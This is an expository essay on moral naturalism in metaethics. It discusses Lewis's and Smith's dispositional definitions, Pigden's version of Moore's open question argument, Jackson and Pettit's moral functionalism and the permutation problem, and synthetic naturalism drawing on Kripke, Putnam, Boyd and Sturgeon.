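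Lewis took his definition to be analytic but not obvious. It could hardly be obvious, since applying it requires deciding which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, and he had to argue for his answers. If he is right, the equivalence passes all four tests: it is necessary, knowable by reflection and true by meaning, and its two sides refer to the same property. Moore's question whether it is good to desire to desire something would then feel open only because few people have thought the matter through. We would still have to observe human psychology to find out which things are values.

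The definition may seem to make values depend too much on us, because it suggests that cruelty would have been good if people had been disposed to value it. Pigden thinks that "good" is a rigid designator, so the definition should refer to what we are *actually* disposed to value. Cruelty would then not have been good even if everyone had come to value it, and the definition is still necessary.

Smith's definition, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), is that the right act is the one we would desire ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Smith's earlier paper (1989), also called *Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes the attraction of such theories: they show an analytic connection between believing that an act is right and desiring to do it. The 1994 book also explains how the definition could be true without being obvious. A person masters the word "right" by becoming disposed to reason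 in certain ways, which we can write down as platitudes. One is that people who judge an act right are usually disposed to do it. Another is that when two people disagree about whether an act is right, at most one of them is correct. An analysis puts the platitudes into a system. Someone can reason in accordance with them all her life without having done this. (Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit also start from platitudes, but they use them to define the moral words all at once.)

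Smith's definition is not obviously naturalistic, since "fully rational" may be a normative term. If it is, the definition resembles "what one ought to desire", which Moore was eventually willing to allow. Smith reaches naturalism by adding that if there is some natural feature we would all want acts to have if we were fully rational, that feature is rightness. Even if the definition is true by meaning, this further claim is not, and someone who doubts it may understand "right" perfectly.

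### Pigden's repair

Moore's assumption can be weakened to say that if two expressions mean the same, speakers who had reflected *fully* would see that they do. The definition of a circle is then no longer a counterexample, since the child comes to accept it. But Lewis's critic must now show that Lewis's definition would remain doubtful after full reflection. If full reflection leaves no truth about meaning undiscovered, whether the definition would remain doubtful is exactly what Lewis and his critic disagree about. If full reflection is just the care that philosophers usually take, they may miss something, so a question that still seems open to them is evidence of a difference in meaning but not proof.

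Pigden settles for evidence. His version of the argument, as restated by Pigden, in *Identifying Goodness*, comes to this:

1. Whichever natural predicate we take from those that people have considered so far, some competent speakers find it obvious that it could apply to something that is not good.
2. When some competent speakers find a difference in meaning between two expressions obvious, their opinion is evidence of a difference but does not prove it.
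3. So "good" is probably not synonymous with any natural predicate.

Pigden's premise escapes the paradox because it applies only to people who think they can conceive of a case in which one expression applies and the other does not. Mere doubt about a definition is not enough. A child who is unsure about the definition of a circle has not thought of a circle that fails to fit it. Some definitions also pass Pigden's test. He thinks that "yellow" means, roughly, whatever property gives us yellow sensations under normal conditions, and that people learn this connection along with the word.

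According to Pigden, Lewis's definition does fail this test. Martin Luther would have found it absurd to treat the desires of fallen human beings as a guide to the good. The King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, who thinks humans are vermin, would expect even the best of them to rank their own species too high. Lewis replied that critics need more than general remarks about human depravity. They should describe some particular thing that is good though ideal people would not value it, or bad though they would. Pigden takes an example from science fiction. If human beings spread through the galaxy and ruined every planet they reached, it might be good, from the point of view of the universe, for humanity to be destroyed. Yet even ideal human beings would presumably go on desiring, and desiring to desire, that humanity survive.

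The example is good, but Lewis has some room to reply. Pigden says that a skilful writer can get readers to sympathise with the exterminators for a moment. If they sympathise because they have vividly imagined the ruined planets, their sympathy may indicate what they would value if they imagined everything that vividly, and then the definition and the story lead to the same verdict. Pigden would answer that the sympathy would not last. The counterexample depends on what ideal people would want, and neither Lewis nor Pigden can do more than guess at that.

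The repaired argument also falls short of Moore's conclusion, because it extends to all natural predicates only by induction from past failures. Pigden adds that anyone who expects success must suppose there is a definition that nobody has thought of and that no competent speaker would be inclined to dissent from. But on his own premises, a definition can be correct even if some competent speakers dissent from it, since their dissent is only evidence. Requiring universal agreement brings back the assumption he gave up. The past failures do give some reason to doubt that the next definition will do better. But synthetic naturalists never claimed to have a definition, so Pigden needs a separate argument against them.

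### How to tell whether a definition is correct

Pigden says that establishing an unobvious analytic truth takes hypotheses, tests and sometimes empirical research. We can treat a definition as a guess about the rule speakers follow, predict what they will say about new cases if they follow it, and check whether they say it. If the definition of a lie is right, speakers will, on reflection, say that the host's remark is a lie and that an honest mistake is not. For moral words, the platitudes are also evidence. Eriksson and Francén (2024), in *Platitudes and opacity*, say that in Smith's theory any analysis of moral terms must capture them.

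Sometimes usage doesn't settle which definition is correct. Langford imagines a person who easily sorts triangles into isosceles and not isosceles until he is shown an equilateral one and has no idea what to say. "At least two equal sides" and "exactly two equal sides" fit his practice equally well. Michael Beaney, in *Sinn, Bedeutung and the Paradox of Analysis*, holds that analysis should refine our ordinary conceptions, and that a good analysis convinces us, as part of a successful theory, that our ordinary talk was imprecise. A naturalist could defend a definition of "good" on these grounds, but would then be recommending a more exact use of the word, which Moore never objected to. The analytic naturalist claims instead that the definition gives what the word already meant.

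Agreement about cases is not enough to support that claim. "Cube with twelve edges" fits every possible cube, but if Moore and Langford are right, it is not what "cube" means. We also have to know what speakers rely on when they apply a word, which is why it mattered that people have to count the edges. In Lewis's case, we could ask whether people change their minds about what is good when they learn what we would desire to desire under ideal conditions. Suppose a man who admires duelling becomes convinced that nobody who vividly imagined it would want to want it, and stops thinking it good. Lewis's definition predicts this. But the man might simply regard such people as good judges, as he might trust a thermometer over his hand without thinking that heat consists in what thermometers read. To find out, we could ask him whether people who imagined duelling vividly could still be wrong about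 it. His answer would be some evidence for Lewis if he says this makes no sense, even after others describe how it might happen, and for Pigden if he treats it as an open question.

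## “Right is whatever plays the rightness role”: moral functionalism

Lewis and Smith each set out to define one moral word. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit think that moral words get their meanings together, from their places in everyday moral thinking, so defining any of them requires defining them all at once. They call this view moral functionalism, after a theory about the mind on which "pain" means, roughly, whatever inner state injuries tend to cause and people try to end. Moral functionalism is the fullest attempt to define moral words in a way that is true by meaning but not obvious.

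### Three kinds of clause

In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) start from what they call folk morality, the moral opinions and habits of reasoning that ordinary people share, and sort its contents into three kinds of clause. Input clauses lead from a non-moral description to a moral one, as "killing is typically wrong" does. Internal role clauses connect moral words with each other. For example, the best act open to someone is always permissible, which even people who deny that we must always do what is best can accept. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. For example, people who believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. Parents teach all three when they point out examples of right and wrong, show children how to reason with moral words, and indicate what behaviour a moral judgement calls for.

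Jackson and Pettit's main evidence is the way people argue about moral theories. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that brings about the most happiness. Some critics object that utilitarians would have to approve of punishing an innocent person if enough people benefited, which conflicts with an input clause. Others appeal to an internal role clause, objecting that it is sometimes permissible to do less than the best, or to an output clause, objecting that nobody could live up to such a demanding theory. Suppose utilitarians answered every such objection to everyone's satisfaction. Jackson and Pettit think the argument would then be over because, according to moral functionalism, utilitarians would have shown that their principle fits the clauses that give "right" its meaning.

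This gives the view some support, but a non-naturalist can explain the same thing. If our considered judgements are the best evidence we have about what is right, a theory that fits all of them has as much support as a moral theory can get. It doesn't follow that the judgements give the word "right" its meaning.

### Defining all the words at once

Defining "right" in terms of "wrong" and "wrong" in terms of "right" would be circular. Jackson and Pettit avoid this with a method that Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis developed for the theoretical terms of science. It works rather like solving simultaneous equations. Neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 4 gives the value of x, but together they give x = 7 and y = 3.

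Suppose that folk morality contained only four clauses:

1. Helping someone in need is usually right.
2. Breaking a promise is usually wrong.
3. No act is both right and wrong.
4. People who believe that an act is right tend to do it.

The first step is to join the clauses with "and". The second is to replace each moral word with a variable, x₁ for "right" and x₂ for "wrong". The result is "helping someone in need usually has x₁, and breaking a promise usually has x₂, and no act has both x₁ and x₂, and people who believe that an act has x₁ tend to do it". Putting "there are properties x₁ and x₂ such that" in front gives the theory's Ramsey sentence, which is true if some pair of properties is related to each other and to human behaviour in these ways. The third step is to define "right" and "wrong". An act is right if and only if there are two properties related in these ways and the act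 has the first. An act is wrong if and only if it has the second.

Jackson and Pettit's general formula, for a theory with n moral words, is:

(A) y is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [y has xᵢ & T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

Here "∃x₁" means "there is a property x₁ such that", T is the whole string of clauses with variables in place of the moral words, and xᵢ is the variable that replaced "right". No moral word appears after "if and only if", so the definition isn't circular.

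We still have to find out which properties fit. In the toy theory, let x₁ be the property of making people happier overall and x₂ the property of making them less happy. Helping people usually makes them happier, and breaking promises usually makes them less happy. No act has both properties, and people are inclined to do what they think will make others happier. So this pair fits all four clauses. But having most people's approval and having most people's disapproval also fit. If we add the clause "an act that most people approve of can still be wrong", the second pair no longer fits. If we also add "punishing an innocent person is wrong even if it makes people happier overall", the first pair no longer fits either. Folk morality has many clauses, and Jackson and Pettit hope that together they will leave one property in each place.

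Few speakers could write down anything like (A), but they don't have to, as with Smith's definition. Van Roojen (1995), reviewing the paper in which Jackson and Pettit first set out the theory, explains that someone can believe an act is right just by being disposed to draw the inferences the definition warrants, for example by treating similar cases alike and preferring fairer options.

A follower of Moore might accept (A) and add that the property that fills its first place is non-natural. Jackson and Pettit call this a mistake, because non-naturalists of Moore's kind say that only moral words can pick out rightness, and (A) picks it out without any. But they admit that (A) leaves open whether the property is of a kind that the natural sciences deal with. So even if (A) is true by meaning, Jackson needs a separate argument for naturalism, and he gives one from supervenience (the thesis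 that there can be no moral difference without a non-moral one).

### Why Moore's question feels open

People's present moral opinions conflict, sometimes within one person. Many think it right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone into its path for the same result, and struggle to explain the difference. If the clauses contradict each other, no properties can satisfy all of them. In his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, Jackson therefore bases the definition on what he calls mature folk morality, which is what folk morality would become after enough debate and critical reflection.

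According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral naturalism, Jackson's main answer to Moore is that asking whether pleasant things are good is in effect asking whether "pleasure is good" will be among the clauses of mature folk morality. Nobody knows yet, so the question feels open. It would be closed for someone who knew how the debate ended and which properties fit the surviving clauses.

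Moral functionalism has an a priori part and an a posteriori part, which Jackson sets out in a passage quoted in Robinson's *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*. It is a priori that an act is right if and only if it has whatever property plays the rightness role in mature folk morality, and a posteriori which property that is. We need evidence to identify the property because output clauses concern what people tend to do when they believe that an act has a certain property, and we can learn that only by observation. We also need evidence to find out whether a particular act has the property.

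Jackson answers yes to all four of our questions about (A). It is necessary, a priori and true by meaning, and being right is having the property that fills the place. The answers would be different for a claim such as "an act is right if and only if it maximises happiness", even if it were true. It would not be true by meaning alone, and knowing it would take some facts about human beings. It would be necessary only if "right" stands in every possible world for the property that *actually* plays the role, as Pigden suggested for Lewis's definition of value. In practice, though, experience plays only a small part in settling such claims. Jackson and Pettit say that experiments will not decide whether utilitarianism is true, and that people must ask whether they can accept its implications after careful reflection.

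Ashley Lane doubts that even the supposedly a priori part is a priori, since people revise their moral opinions partly because of what they observe. Someone may stop thinking it right to hit disobedient children after reading studies of how children who are hit turn out. A defender can reply that the clause was always "it is wrong to harm children needlessly" and that the studies only show what harms them. The reply works as long as we can separate the moral opinion from the factual one.

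Stephen Yablo's objection to the word "mature" is harder to answer. Suppose that after centuries of debate everyone agrees that animal suffering does not matter, because those who cared about it grew tired of arguing. If this counts as maturity, we can still ask whether our descendants are right, and Moore's question is open again. If it does not count because they reflected badly, the definition depends on a notion of good reflection, which looks like one of the notions Jackson set out to define. Jackson, as quoted by Robinson, says that critical reflection is by definition "what any theory should be subjected to", and that "should" is just what worried Yablo. Hatzimoysis's *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* likewise concludes that a definition through mature folk morality does not reduce the normative to anything else.

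Jackson's best reply is probably to describe the reflection in plain terms. The people debating should know the relevant facts, avoid contradicting themselves, hear every objection and not give up from exhaustion. That would rule out the tired descendants. But we would choose these conditions because we think they lead to better moral views, and it is unclear that we could give a complete list without relying on that thought.

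### When "right" and "wrong" trade places

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith raised a difficulty for definitions of this kind that philosophers call the permutation problem. Suikkanen describes it as the worry that the clauses about moral words are not rich enough to single out one natural property for each. We can see it most clearly in a theory that treats "right" and "wrong" in exactly the same way:

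1. No act is both right and wrong.
2. If an act is right, preventing it is wrong, and if an act is wrong, preventing it is right.
3. If two acts are exactly alike in all non-moral ways, then either both are right or neither is, and either both are wrong or neither is.

Suppose we replace "right" with x₁ and "wrong" with x₂, and look for properties that make every clause of the theory true. If we assume for simplicity that no act both helps and harms people, x₁ can be helping and x₂ harming, because preventing someone from helping is harming and preventing someone from harming is helping. But x₁ can equally be harming and x₂ helping. Without the words "right" and "wrong", the theory doesn't determine which of the two is rightness. Similarly, the equations x + y = 10 and x × y = 21 determine that the two numbers are 3 and 7 but not which of them is x.

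The definition therefore fails. According to (A), an act is right if it has a property that can fill the first place. Both helping and harming can, so both are right. By the same reasoning both are wrong, which contradicts the first clause. Suikkanen's version adds that only one set of properties may fit. On that version no set qualifies, so nothing is right or wrong.

Colour words have a similar problem. "Red is more similar to orange than to blue" is a platitude, but removing the colour words leaves only the claim that one colour is more similar to a second than to a third, which is also true of blue, green and red. Lane (2018), in *A Critique of A Priori Moral Knowledge*, explains that for Smith people learn colour words partly by looking at samples, so someone who knew only the platitudes would not have mastered the words.

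Jackson and Pettit's input clauses can serve as the samples. If we add "helping someone in need is usually right" to the symmetrical theory, harming no longer fits the first place. An output clause can also break the symmetry. If people tend to do what they believe is right, and are more inclined to help than to harm, helping must fill the first place. Oddly, though, the same clauses would make harming right among people who preferred harming, unless we again specify that we mean the property that actually plays the role for us.

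An exact swap is therefore unlikely in the full theory, but the clauses that prevent it are the ones people dispute. Hardly anyone denies that no act is both right and wrong, whereas people agree much less about which kinds of act are right. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, argues that if folk morality is weak enough for us to be sure that some properties satisfy it, several sets of properties may do so. If we strengthen it until only one set could satisfy it, we can no longer be sure that any does.

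How serious this is depends partly on which words we have to remove. One platitude Smith mentions is that right acts in some way express equal concern and respect. This seems informative, but "respect" may be a moral word too, and replacing it with a variable makes the platitude much less informative. Van Roojen raises the same question about "reason" and "rational". Replacing them makes it easier to find rival sets of properties that fit, but if we keep them, it is doubtful that we have defined moral words in natural terms.

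Jackson and Pettit allow that there may be some indeterminacy in ethics. If the best theory leaves it unsettled whether a lie told to spare someone's feelings is wrong, two slightly different properties might fit the place of "wrong" equally well. We accept the same kind of indeterminacy for "bald". But a definition that allowed rightness to be either maximising happiness or respecting rights would not settle the question that most people want a theory of rightness to answer.

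### Disputing the clauses

When two people argue about whether intentional killing is always wrong except in self-defence, they seem to mean the same thing by "wrong" throughout, whoever wins. But if input clauses give the word its meaning, someone who changes a clause seems to change the meaning. Jackson and Pettit say that this objection comes up regularly but does not stand up to scrutiny.

They reply in part that verdicts and meanings are closely linked. What physicists claim when they say that electrons exist depends on what they mean by "electron". This is true, but the objector can agree, because she denies only that what we mean by a word depends on our verdicts.

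They do better when they ask what else could give moral words their meanings. Each speaker's intention to mean what others mean isn't enough. People can fail to do what they intend, and even if they all succeeded, this would show that they meant the same thing without showing what it was. A non-naturalist might say that "wrong" means what it does because it stands for a certain non-natural property, but would then have to explain how the word came to stand for that property, and why it stands for the same one when anyone uses it.

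In a footnote, Jackson and Pettit consider the word "poisonous". People can disagree about which substances are poisonous without meaning different things by the word, but only because they agree on what it takes to be poisonous. But moral disputes are often about what it takes for an act to be wrong. A utilitarian and a critic may disagree about whether an act is wrong even when both know all the facts about the case, whereas people may disagree about whether a mushroom is poisonous because one of them doesn't know what it contains.

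Mature folk morality may provide a better answer. If what both people mean by "wrong" depends on where the debate would end, the disputed clause is not yet part of the meaning for either of them, and they are arguing about whether it would survive. The meaning then stays the same throughout, as the objector wanted. But Robinson points out that Jackson also explains moral debate in a different way, by saying that we can argue sensibly because we already share certain tenets, which may later change. If a friend says that it would be a betrayal not to testify for Jones, and this settles the matter, it does so because we both accept now that friends should not betray each other. Robinson doubts that a commitment to the results of future reflection can override such present opinions in deciding what people mean. Similarly, an author who writes in a preface that some claims in the book must be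 false has not withdrawn any of them.

The objection also applies once the debate is over. Nick Zangwill argues that someone could reject the mature consensus without being confused about words. Suppose that mature folk morality permits eating meat and one woman, who has followed every argument, still thinks it wrong. We would naturally say that she disagrees with everyone else about morality. But if the clauses of mature folk morality give "wrong" its meaning, she must have misunderstood the word or be using it in her own sense. Jackson and Pettit could reply that her dissent shows the debate has not finished, but then one stubborn person could prevent mature folk morality from ever existing.

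It is also unclear whether the definition is analytic at all. Jackson and Pettit accept that there might be no properties that fit every clause perfectly, and they recommend adjusting the clauses, as people did with "atom". Atoms were supposed to be impossible to split, but when physicists split them, people dropped that requirement instead of concluding that there were no atoms. Jackson and Pettit also say that they never aimed to be strictly faithful to our current moral concepts. This is sensible advice, but, like Beaney's proposal that analysis should refine our ordinary conceptions, it recommends a better meaning for "right" instead of reporting the one the word already has.

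### Disputes that reflection would not end

So far we have assumed that reflection would eventually produce agreement. Jackson and Pettit hope it would. If it would not, they say, there would be several mature folk moralities, similar in many ways but different enough that "right" would mean something slightly different in each. Most moral disagreements between their adherents would still be real, but some would be merely verbal. Jackson and Pettit consider this a significant drawback that we may have to accept.

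Robinson tries to show that moral functionalism has an implausible consequence. Two people who argue about whether football players may punch the ball don't really disagree if one means Australian football and the other means soccer. In an argument about voluntary euthanasia, one person might hold that human life is sacrosanct, and the other that relieving suffering and respecting people's choices matter more. If reflection would never bring them to agree, moral functionalism implies that they don't really disagree either. Few people who have had this argument would accept that. Robinson adds that since nobody knows which mature morality they would end up with, nobody could tell whether any particular moral dispute was real.

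Jackson and Pettit reply that every account of moral language faces the problem that people who seem to disagree about what is right may be talking about different things. What a person means by a word is a contingent fact that we can discover only by investigation, as we do when compiling an English–Croatian dictionary. So the problem arises for expressivists and non-naturalists too.

That much is true, but the theories differ about when it happens. For an expressivist, two people mean the same by "right" if they use it to express the same attitude. They can both express approval while approving of opposite things, so the argument about euthanasia remains a disagreement however long it lasts. On Jackson and Pettit's account, what people mean depends on which things they would call right after reflection, so disputes become verbal precisely when reflection cannot settle them. These include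 many of the disputes in which people are surest that they disagree. Robinson concludes that we should recognise a kind of disagreement between people whose moral concepts differ, even though their claims do not strictly contradict each other. A moral functionalist could adopt this proposal, but would then have to explain what the two people disagree about, since it can't be whether the act has the property either of them means by "right".

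## “Water is H2O”: identities found by experience, and goodness on the same model

Lewis, Smith and Jackson looked for definitions of moral words that would be true by meaning. Synthetic naturalists think nobody needs such definitions. Chemists discovered by experiment that water is H2O, and they could not have learned this by reflecting on the word "water". Yet if Kripke is right, water could not have been anything else. Synthetic naturalists hope to show the same is true of goodness, so they need to explain how a truth can be both necessary and discovered by experience.

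### How a discovery can be necessary

Names work differently from descriptions when we talk about what might have happened. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, use the example of Aristotle, who taught Alexander the Great but might have entered another profession, in which case someone else might have taught Alexander. When we describe this possibility, "Aristotle" still stands for Aristotle, but "the teacher of Alexander" stands for the other man. "Aristotle" is therefore a rigid designator, unlike "the teacher of Alexander".

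If two rigid designators "a" and "b" stand for the same thing, "a is b" is necessarily true. The proof is short:

1. Everything is necessarily identical with itself, so it is true of a that it is necessarily identical with a.
2. If a is b, then whatever is true of a is true of b.
3. So if a is b, it is true of b that it is necessarily identical with a.

Ruth Barcan Marcus published a formal proof in 1947 that if x is y, then x is necessarily y, and Kripke's lectures made the result widely known. The proof doesn't make "Aristotle is the teacher of Alexander" a necessary truth. Aristotle could not have failed to be himself, but someone else might have taught Alexander, so the sentence might have been false. That is why the expressions on both sides have to be rigid.

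The Greeks called a bright "star" they saw after sunset Hesperus, and one they saw before dawn Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. Someone could understand both names and still doubt that they stood for the same thing, and astronomers had to observe the sky to learn that they did. But both names are rigid, so "Hesperus is Phosphorus" could not have been false. If Mars had been the bright object before dawn, the Greeks might have called Mars "Phosphorus", but Venus would still have been Venus. Once observation has shown that there is one planet, the proof shows, without further observation, that the identity is necessary.

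"Water is H2O" is the same sort of truth if "water" is a rigid designator for a kind of liquid. It may not seem to be that sort of truth, because we can easily imagine the stuff in the lakes turning out to have a different composition.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a compound other than H2O, with a long formula that he shortens to XYZ. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word means the same there, but after analysing a sample they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

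In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam considers an Earthling called Oscar and his exact double on Twin Earth, who have the same thoughts, feelings and beliefs about what they call "water". He argues that Oscar's word nevertheless stood for H2O and his double's for XYZ. If someone had brought Oscar a glass of XYZ, he would have mistakenly called it water.

On Putnam's account, people can teach the word "water" by pointing at a glass and saying "this is water". They mean that something is water if it is the same liquid as this, provided the glass contains what people usually call water and not, say, gin. It may take a great deal of research to establish whether two samples are the same liquid. So the word could stand for H2O before anyone had heard of hydrogen. If we imagine a planet whose lakes are full of another liquid, we are imagining a planet without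 water, not one where water is something else.

Putnam adds an example without science fiction. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two were exactly alike, but when he said "elm" he still referred to elms. He concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". If so, the kind of introspection Moore relied on may not show what a word stands for.

### What Moore's argument loses

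In 1808 the chemist John Dalton thought that a particle of water contained one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen. If someone had asked him whether water was H2O, he would have said no, although he understood the word "water". The question was open even though water was H2O.

Moore needed the premise that expressions with different meanings stand for different properties. A person can understand both "water" and "H2O" and still doubt that they apply to the same stuff. If this shows that the two differ in meaning, Moore's premise is false. Brogaard and Slote instead base the naturalist's reply on the theory that the meaning of a word like "water" is what it stands for, which was also Moore's theory. On this theory, "water" and "H2O" have the same meaning, and the premise is true. But then Moore's other bridging premise, that competent speakers can always see on reflection that two expressions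 mean the same, is false. Neither sense of "meaning" makes both premises true.

Putnam used the point explicitly against Moore in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), and David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon (2003) made it part of the case for moral naturalism. The point removes an objection to naturalism but doesn't give us a reason to be naturalists. In 1979 Robert Adams used the water model to defend the view that wrongness is the property of being contrary to the commands of a loving God. Copp (2006), in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethical Theory*, counts divine command theories as a kind of moral realism, but they make moral properties supernatural. A naturalist therefore also has to say which natural property goodness might be, or at least why we should think it is one.

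### Goodness as a cluster

Boyd (1988) makes a detailed proposal in *How to Be a Moral Realist*. He offers it as an example of how naturalists could use then-recent work in the philosophy of science, and doesn't claim to prove it.

Boyd thinks that some natural kinds have no formula like H2O. Healthy people tend to have several features together, such as energy, a good appetite and resistance to disease. These features usually occur together because some of them promote others, or because processes in the body maintain them all. Boyd calls this a homeostatic cluster, after the processes by which a body keeps itself in a steady state. Doctors find out what belongs to the cluster by studying health, not by analysing the word "healthy". When a person has only some of the features, there may be no fact about whether he is healthy. Boyd thinks biological species are like this too. A definition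 that removed the borderline cases would hide the fact that new species develop gradually out of old ones.

Boyd suggests that goodness is another such cluster. Human beings have physical and medical needs, and probably also needs for love and friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art and recreation. In moderation, the things that satisfy these needs support one another. Certain attitudes and institutions help to keep them together, probably including mutual respect, political democracy and access to education. On his view, moral goodness consists of these goods and whatever unifies them. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it tends to produce the goods or sustain what unifies them. A free public library, for example, helps people learn what they want to know, gives lonely people somewhere to go and helps citizens govern themselves.

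Boyd compares acting well with designing a car. Economy, comfort and performance can conflict, but a good engineer balances them and looks for improvements that allow more of each. Boyd also thinks history has provided something like experiments. On his account, people could not have understood what democracy contributes to human life before there were democracies, and the first democracies made it easier to see what was wrong with slavery.

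If Boyd is right, "a thing is good if and only if it fosters the cluster" states an identity but is neither a priori nor analytic. Whether it is necessary is a harder question than it is for water. Boyd later added that a cluster's features can change over time while it remains the same cluster, as the traits of a species can. "Good" may then stand for one cluster in every possible world although different things belong to it in different worlds, and in some imaginary cases there will be no answer to whether something is good.

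Boyd's proposal depends on human goods supporting one another. A violinist who practises ten hours a day may have to give up most of her friendships, and if such conflicts were typical, there would be no cluster for "good" to stand for. Boyd admits that his defence of realism rests on optimistic empirical claims. The phrase "important human needs" may also seem to include the idea of goodness, if a need is important because life is worse when it goes unmet. This would be a serious fault in an analytic definition, which Boyd isn't offering, but he would still have to show that scientists could find out which needs are important without relying on moral judgement.

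### How "good" could stand for the cluster

On Boyd's theory of reference, a word stands for a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These processes include ways of recognising clear examples, the passing on of roughly true beliefs, and deference to experts. Boyd says that the property then causally regulates the use of the word. Two people can therefore refer to the same property even if they define the word differently or are seriously mistaken about the property. Boyd points out that physicists before Einstein were talking about mass, though they were badly wrong about space and time.

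Boyd thinks that human needs regulate "good" in this way. People can recognise fairly well what they and others need, for reasons that evolution and psychology can explain, and when they learn more about human needs they change their opinions about what is good. He adds that translators identify the moral words of another language by looking for the words its speakers use to discuss human goods and harms.

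One objection to Boyd is that most people have probably thought morality comes from God, which is a large mistake if he is right. He answers that biologists before Darwin attributed the structure of animals to God's design and still learned a great deal about them. Another objection, which philosophers often trace to Karl Marx, is that the interests of powerful people regulate moral talk. In the sixteenth century, for example, talk of the divine right of kings served the king and the aristocracy, not human needs in general. Boyd agrees about the doctrine's origin, but thinks it could not have served the king and the aristocracy unless talk of rights usually had some connection with what ordinary people needed.

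That is a good reply to the claim that needs have no influence on moral language, but Boyd must also show that their influence is of the right kind to determine what "good" stands for. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in *Good on Twin Earth*, points out that we defer to scientists about what water is but not about what is good. Scientific findings matter to our moral views only insofar as we judge them morally relevant. He concludes that the kinds that regulate our moral beliefs are the normatively significant ones, not those that matter for causal explanation. (Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons go further, arguing that moral words don't refer in the way "water" does at all.) Boyd could accept much of this, since he thinks that moral theory is part of our knowledge of human beings. But then we need moral theory, and not just the causal history of the word, to tell which influences on our use of "good"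 are distortions.

### Hitler's depravity

Showing that water is H2O takes more than finding that the two occur together. When chemists pass an electric current through water, it splits into hydrogen and oxygen, with twice as much hydrogen by volume. Water's composition explains this and many other things water does. If goodness is a natural property in the same sense, it too should explain things that people observe.

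In 1977 Gilbert Harman argued that moral properties do not help explain our observations. When a physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", the best explanation of her thought includes a proton. When someone sees children set fire to a cat and thinks that this is wrong, we can explain his thought by his upbringing and his feelings about animals, without assuming that what the children did was wrong.

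Sturgeon replied that we often do explain things by moral facts. Hitler started a war and ordered the murder of millions of people partly because he was morally depraved, and we believe he was depraved because we know he did these things. If he had not been depraved, he would not have done them, and we would not have believed he was. So his depravity helps to explain our belief, as the proton helps to explain the physicist's belief that it is there.

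A non-naturalist can agree that Hitler would have acted differently if he had not been depraved. On most non-naturalist views, he could not have been less depraved without being different in some natural way, for example by hating fewer people. The hatred might have caused the murders, and the depravity might have been a further fact about a man with such hatred. But we could say the same about health. If a woman recovers quickly from influenza because she is healthy, the cells of her immune system fight the virus, but we don't conclude that her health had nothing to do with her recovery. A general word can also explain something that a detailed description misses. Two tyrants may have very different minds, one fanatical and the other coldly ambitious, and "depraved" may capture what led both to treat other people's lives as worthless.

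The comparison with health helps only if depravity consists in a person's psychology in the way that health consists in the condition of the body. The non-naturalist denies this, so Sturgeon's example does not refute her. But it does weaken Harman's contrast between physics and ethics. The physicist can count the trail as evidence of a proton only because she already accepts a good deal of physics, and Harman gave no clear reason why we may not likewise rely on some moral beliefs when we explain what Hitler did.

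Explanations like Sturgeon's could also count for or against a particular identity. Peter Railton suggests that a society that ignores the interests of some of its members is more prone to revolution, and that its injustice can therefore help explain a revolution. If the things we explain by the goodness of people and institutions turned out to be just what Boyd's cluster would produce, this would be evidence that goodness is the cluster. If people were equally loyal to institutions that met their needs and those that did not, this would be evidence that they are not responding to the cluster when they call an institution good.

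Such evidence cannot rule out two distinct properties that always occur together. Chemists face the same difficulty in principle, but nobody supposes that water is a separate substance that accompanies H2O, because a separate substance would have nothing left to explain. Goodness is a harder case, since many philosophers think it gives people reasons to act as well as having effects, and a complete list of its effects might leave those reasons out.

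### Goodness without another name

Sturgeon doubted that we need to find a counterpart to "H2O". In 2003 he defended one-term naturalism, which holds that only moral words name goodness, and Pekka Väyrynen discussed the view in 2021. A one-term naturalist can accept everything Sturgeon says about Hitler, because Sturgeon's explanation mentions depravity but doesn't depend on anyone being able to say what depravity is in non-moral words.

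There is reason to expect that nobody will be able to say this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral naturalism again compares goodness with health. Aliens with a very different biology might be healthy although their bodies were nothing like ours, so no description of a healthy human body tells us what health is. Similarly, a kept promise and a nourishing meal are both good but have little in common physically. Each good thing is good because of its natural features, but a list of all the combinations that would make something good might never end. Boyd agrees that a property can be physical without having a definition in the language of physics. His cluster is a proposal about what goodness consists in, and he doesn't need a definition that fits every good thing and nothing else.

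People in 1750 were in a similar position with water. They had no other name for it that revealed what it was, but they would have been right to think it a natural substance, since it froze, put out fires and rusted iron. The comparison gives one-term naturalists some support, since it shows that people can be right to call something natural before they can say in other terms what it is.

But people in 1750 had plenty of evidence that water had effects, and a one-term naturalist relies on moral explanations for the same kind of evidence about goodness. Because she offers no equivalence, she cannot argue for naturalism by showing that some natural property explains everything we attribute to goodness. She can only argue that goodness itself belongs in our best explanations. If a critic can replace "he was depraved" with "he was full of hatred and indifferent to suffering" without weakening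 the explanation, the explanation does not support the claim that depravity is a natural property. An analytic or synthetic naturalist who identified depravity with those traits would welcome the replacement.

### Two attempts to improve on Boyd

Brogaard and Slote discuss an objection to Boyd that Brink credits to John Bennett. If moral words stand for whatever people first used them to name, we could apparently settle moral disputes by historical research into what those people had in mind. Brogaard and Slote think Boyd can answer this, because nobody ever held a ceremony to name goodness. Instead, people tend, mostly unconsciously, to keep track of what satisfies their needs. What they really need is partly a moral question, so historical research alone can't settle it, just as chemists don't rely on such research to learn what water is.

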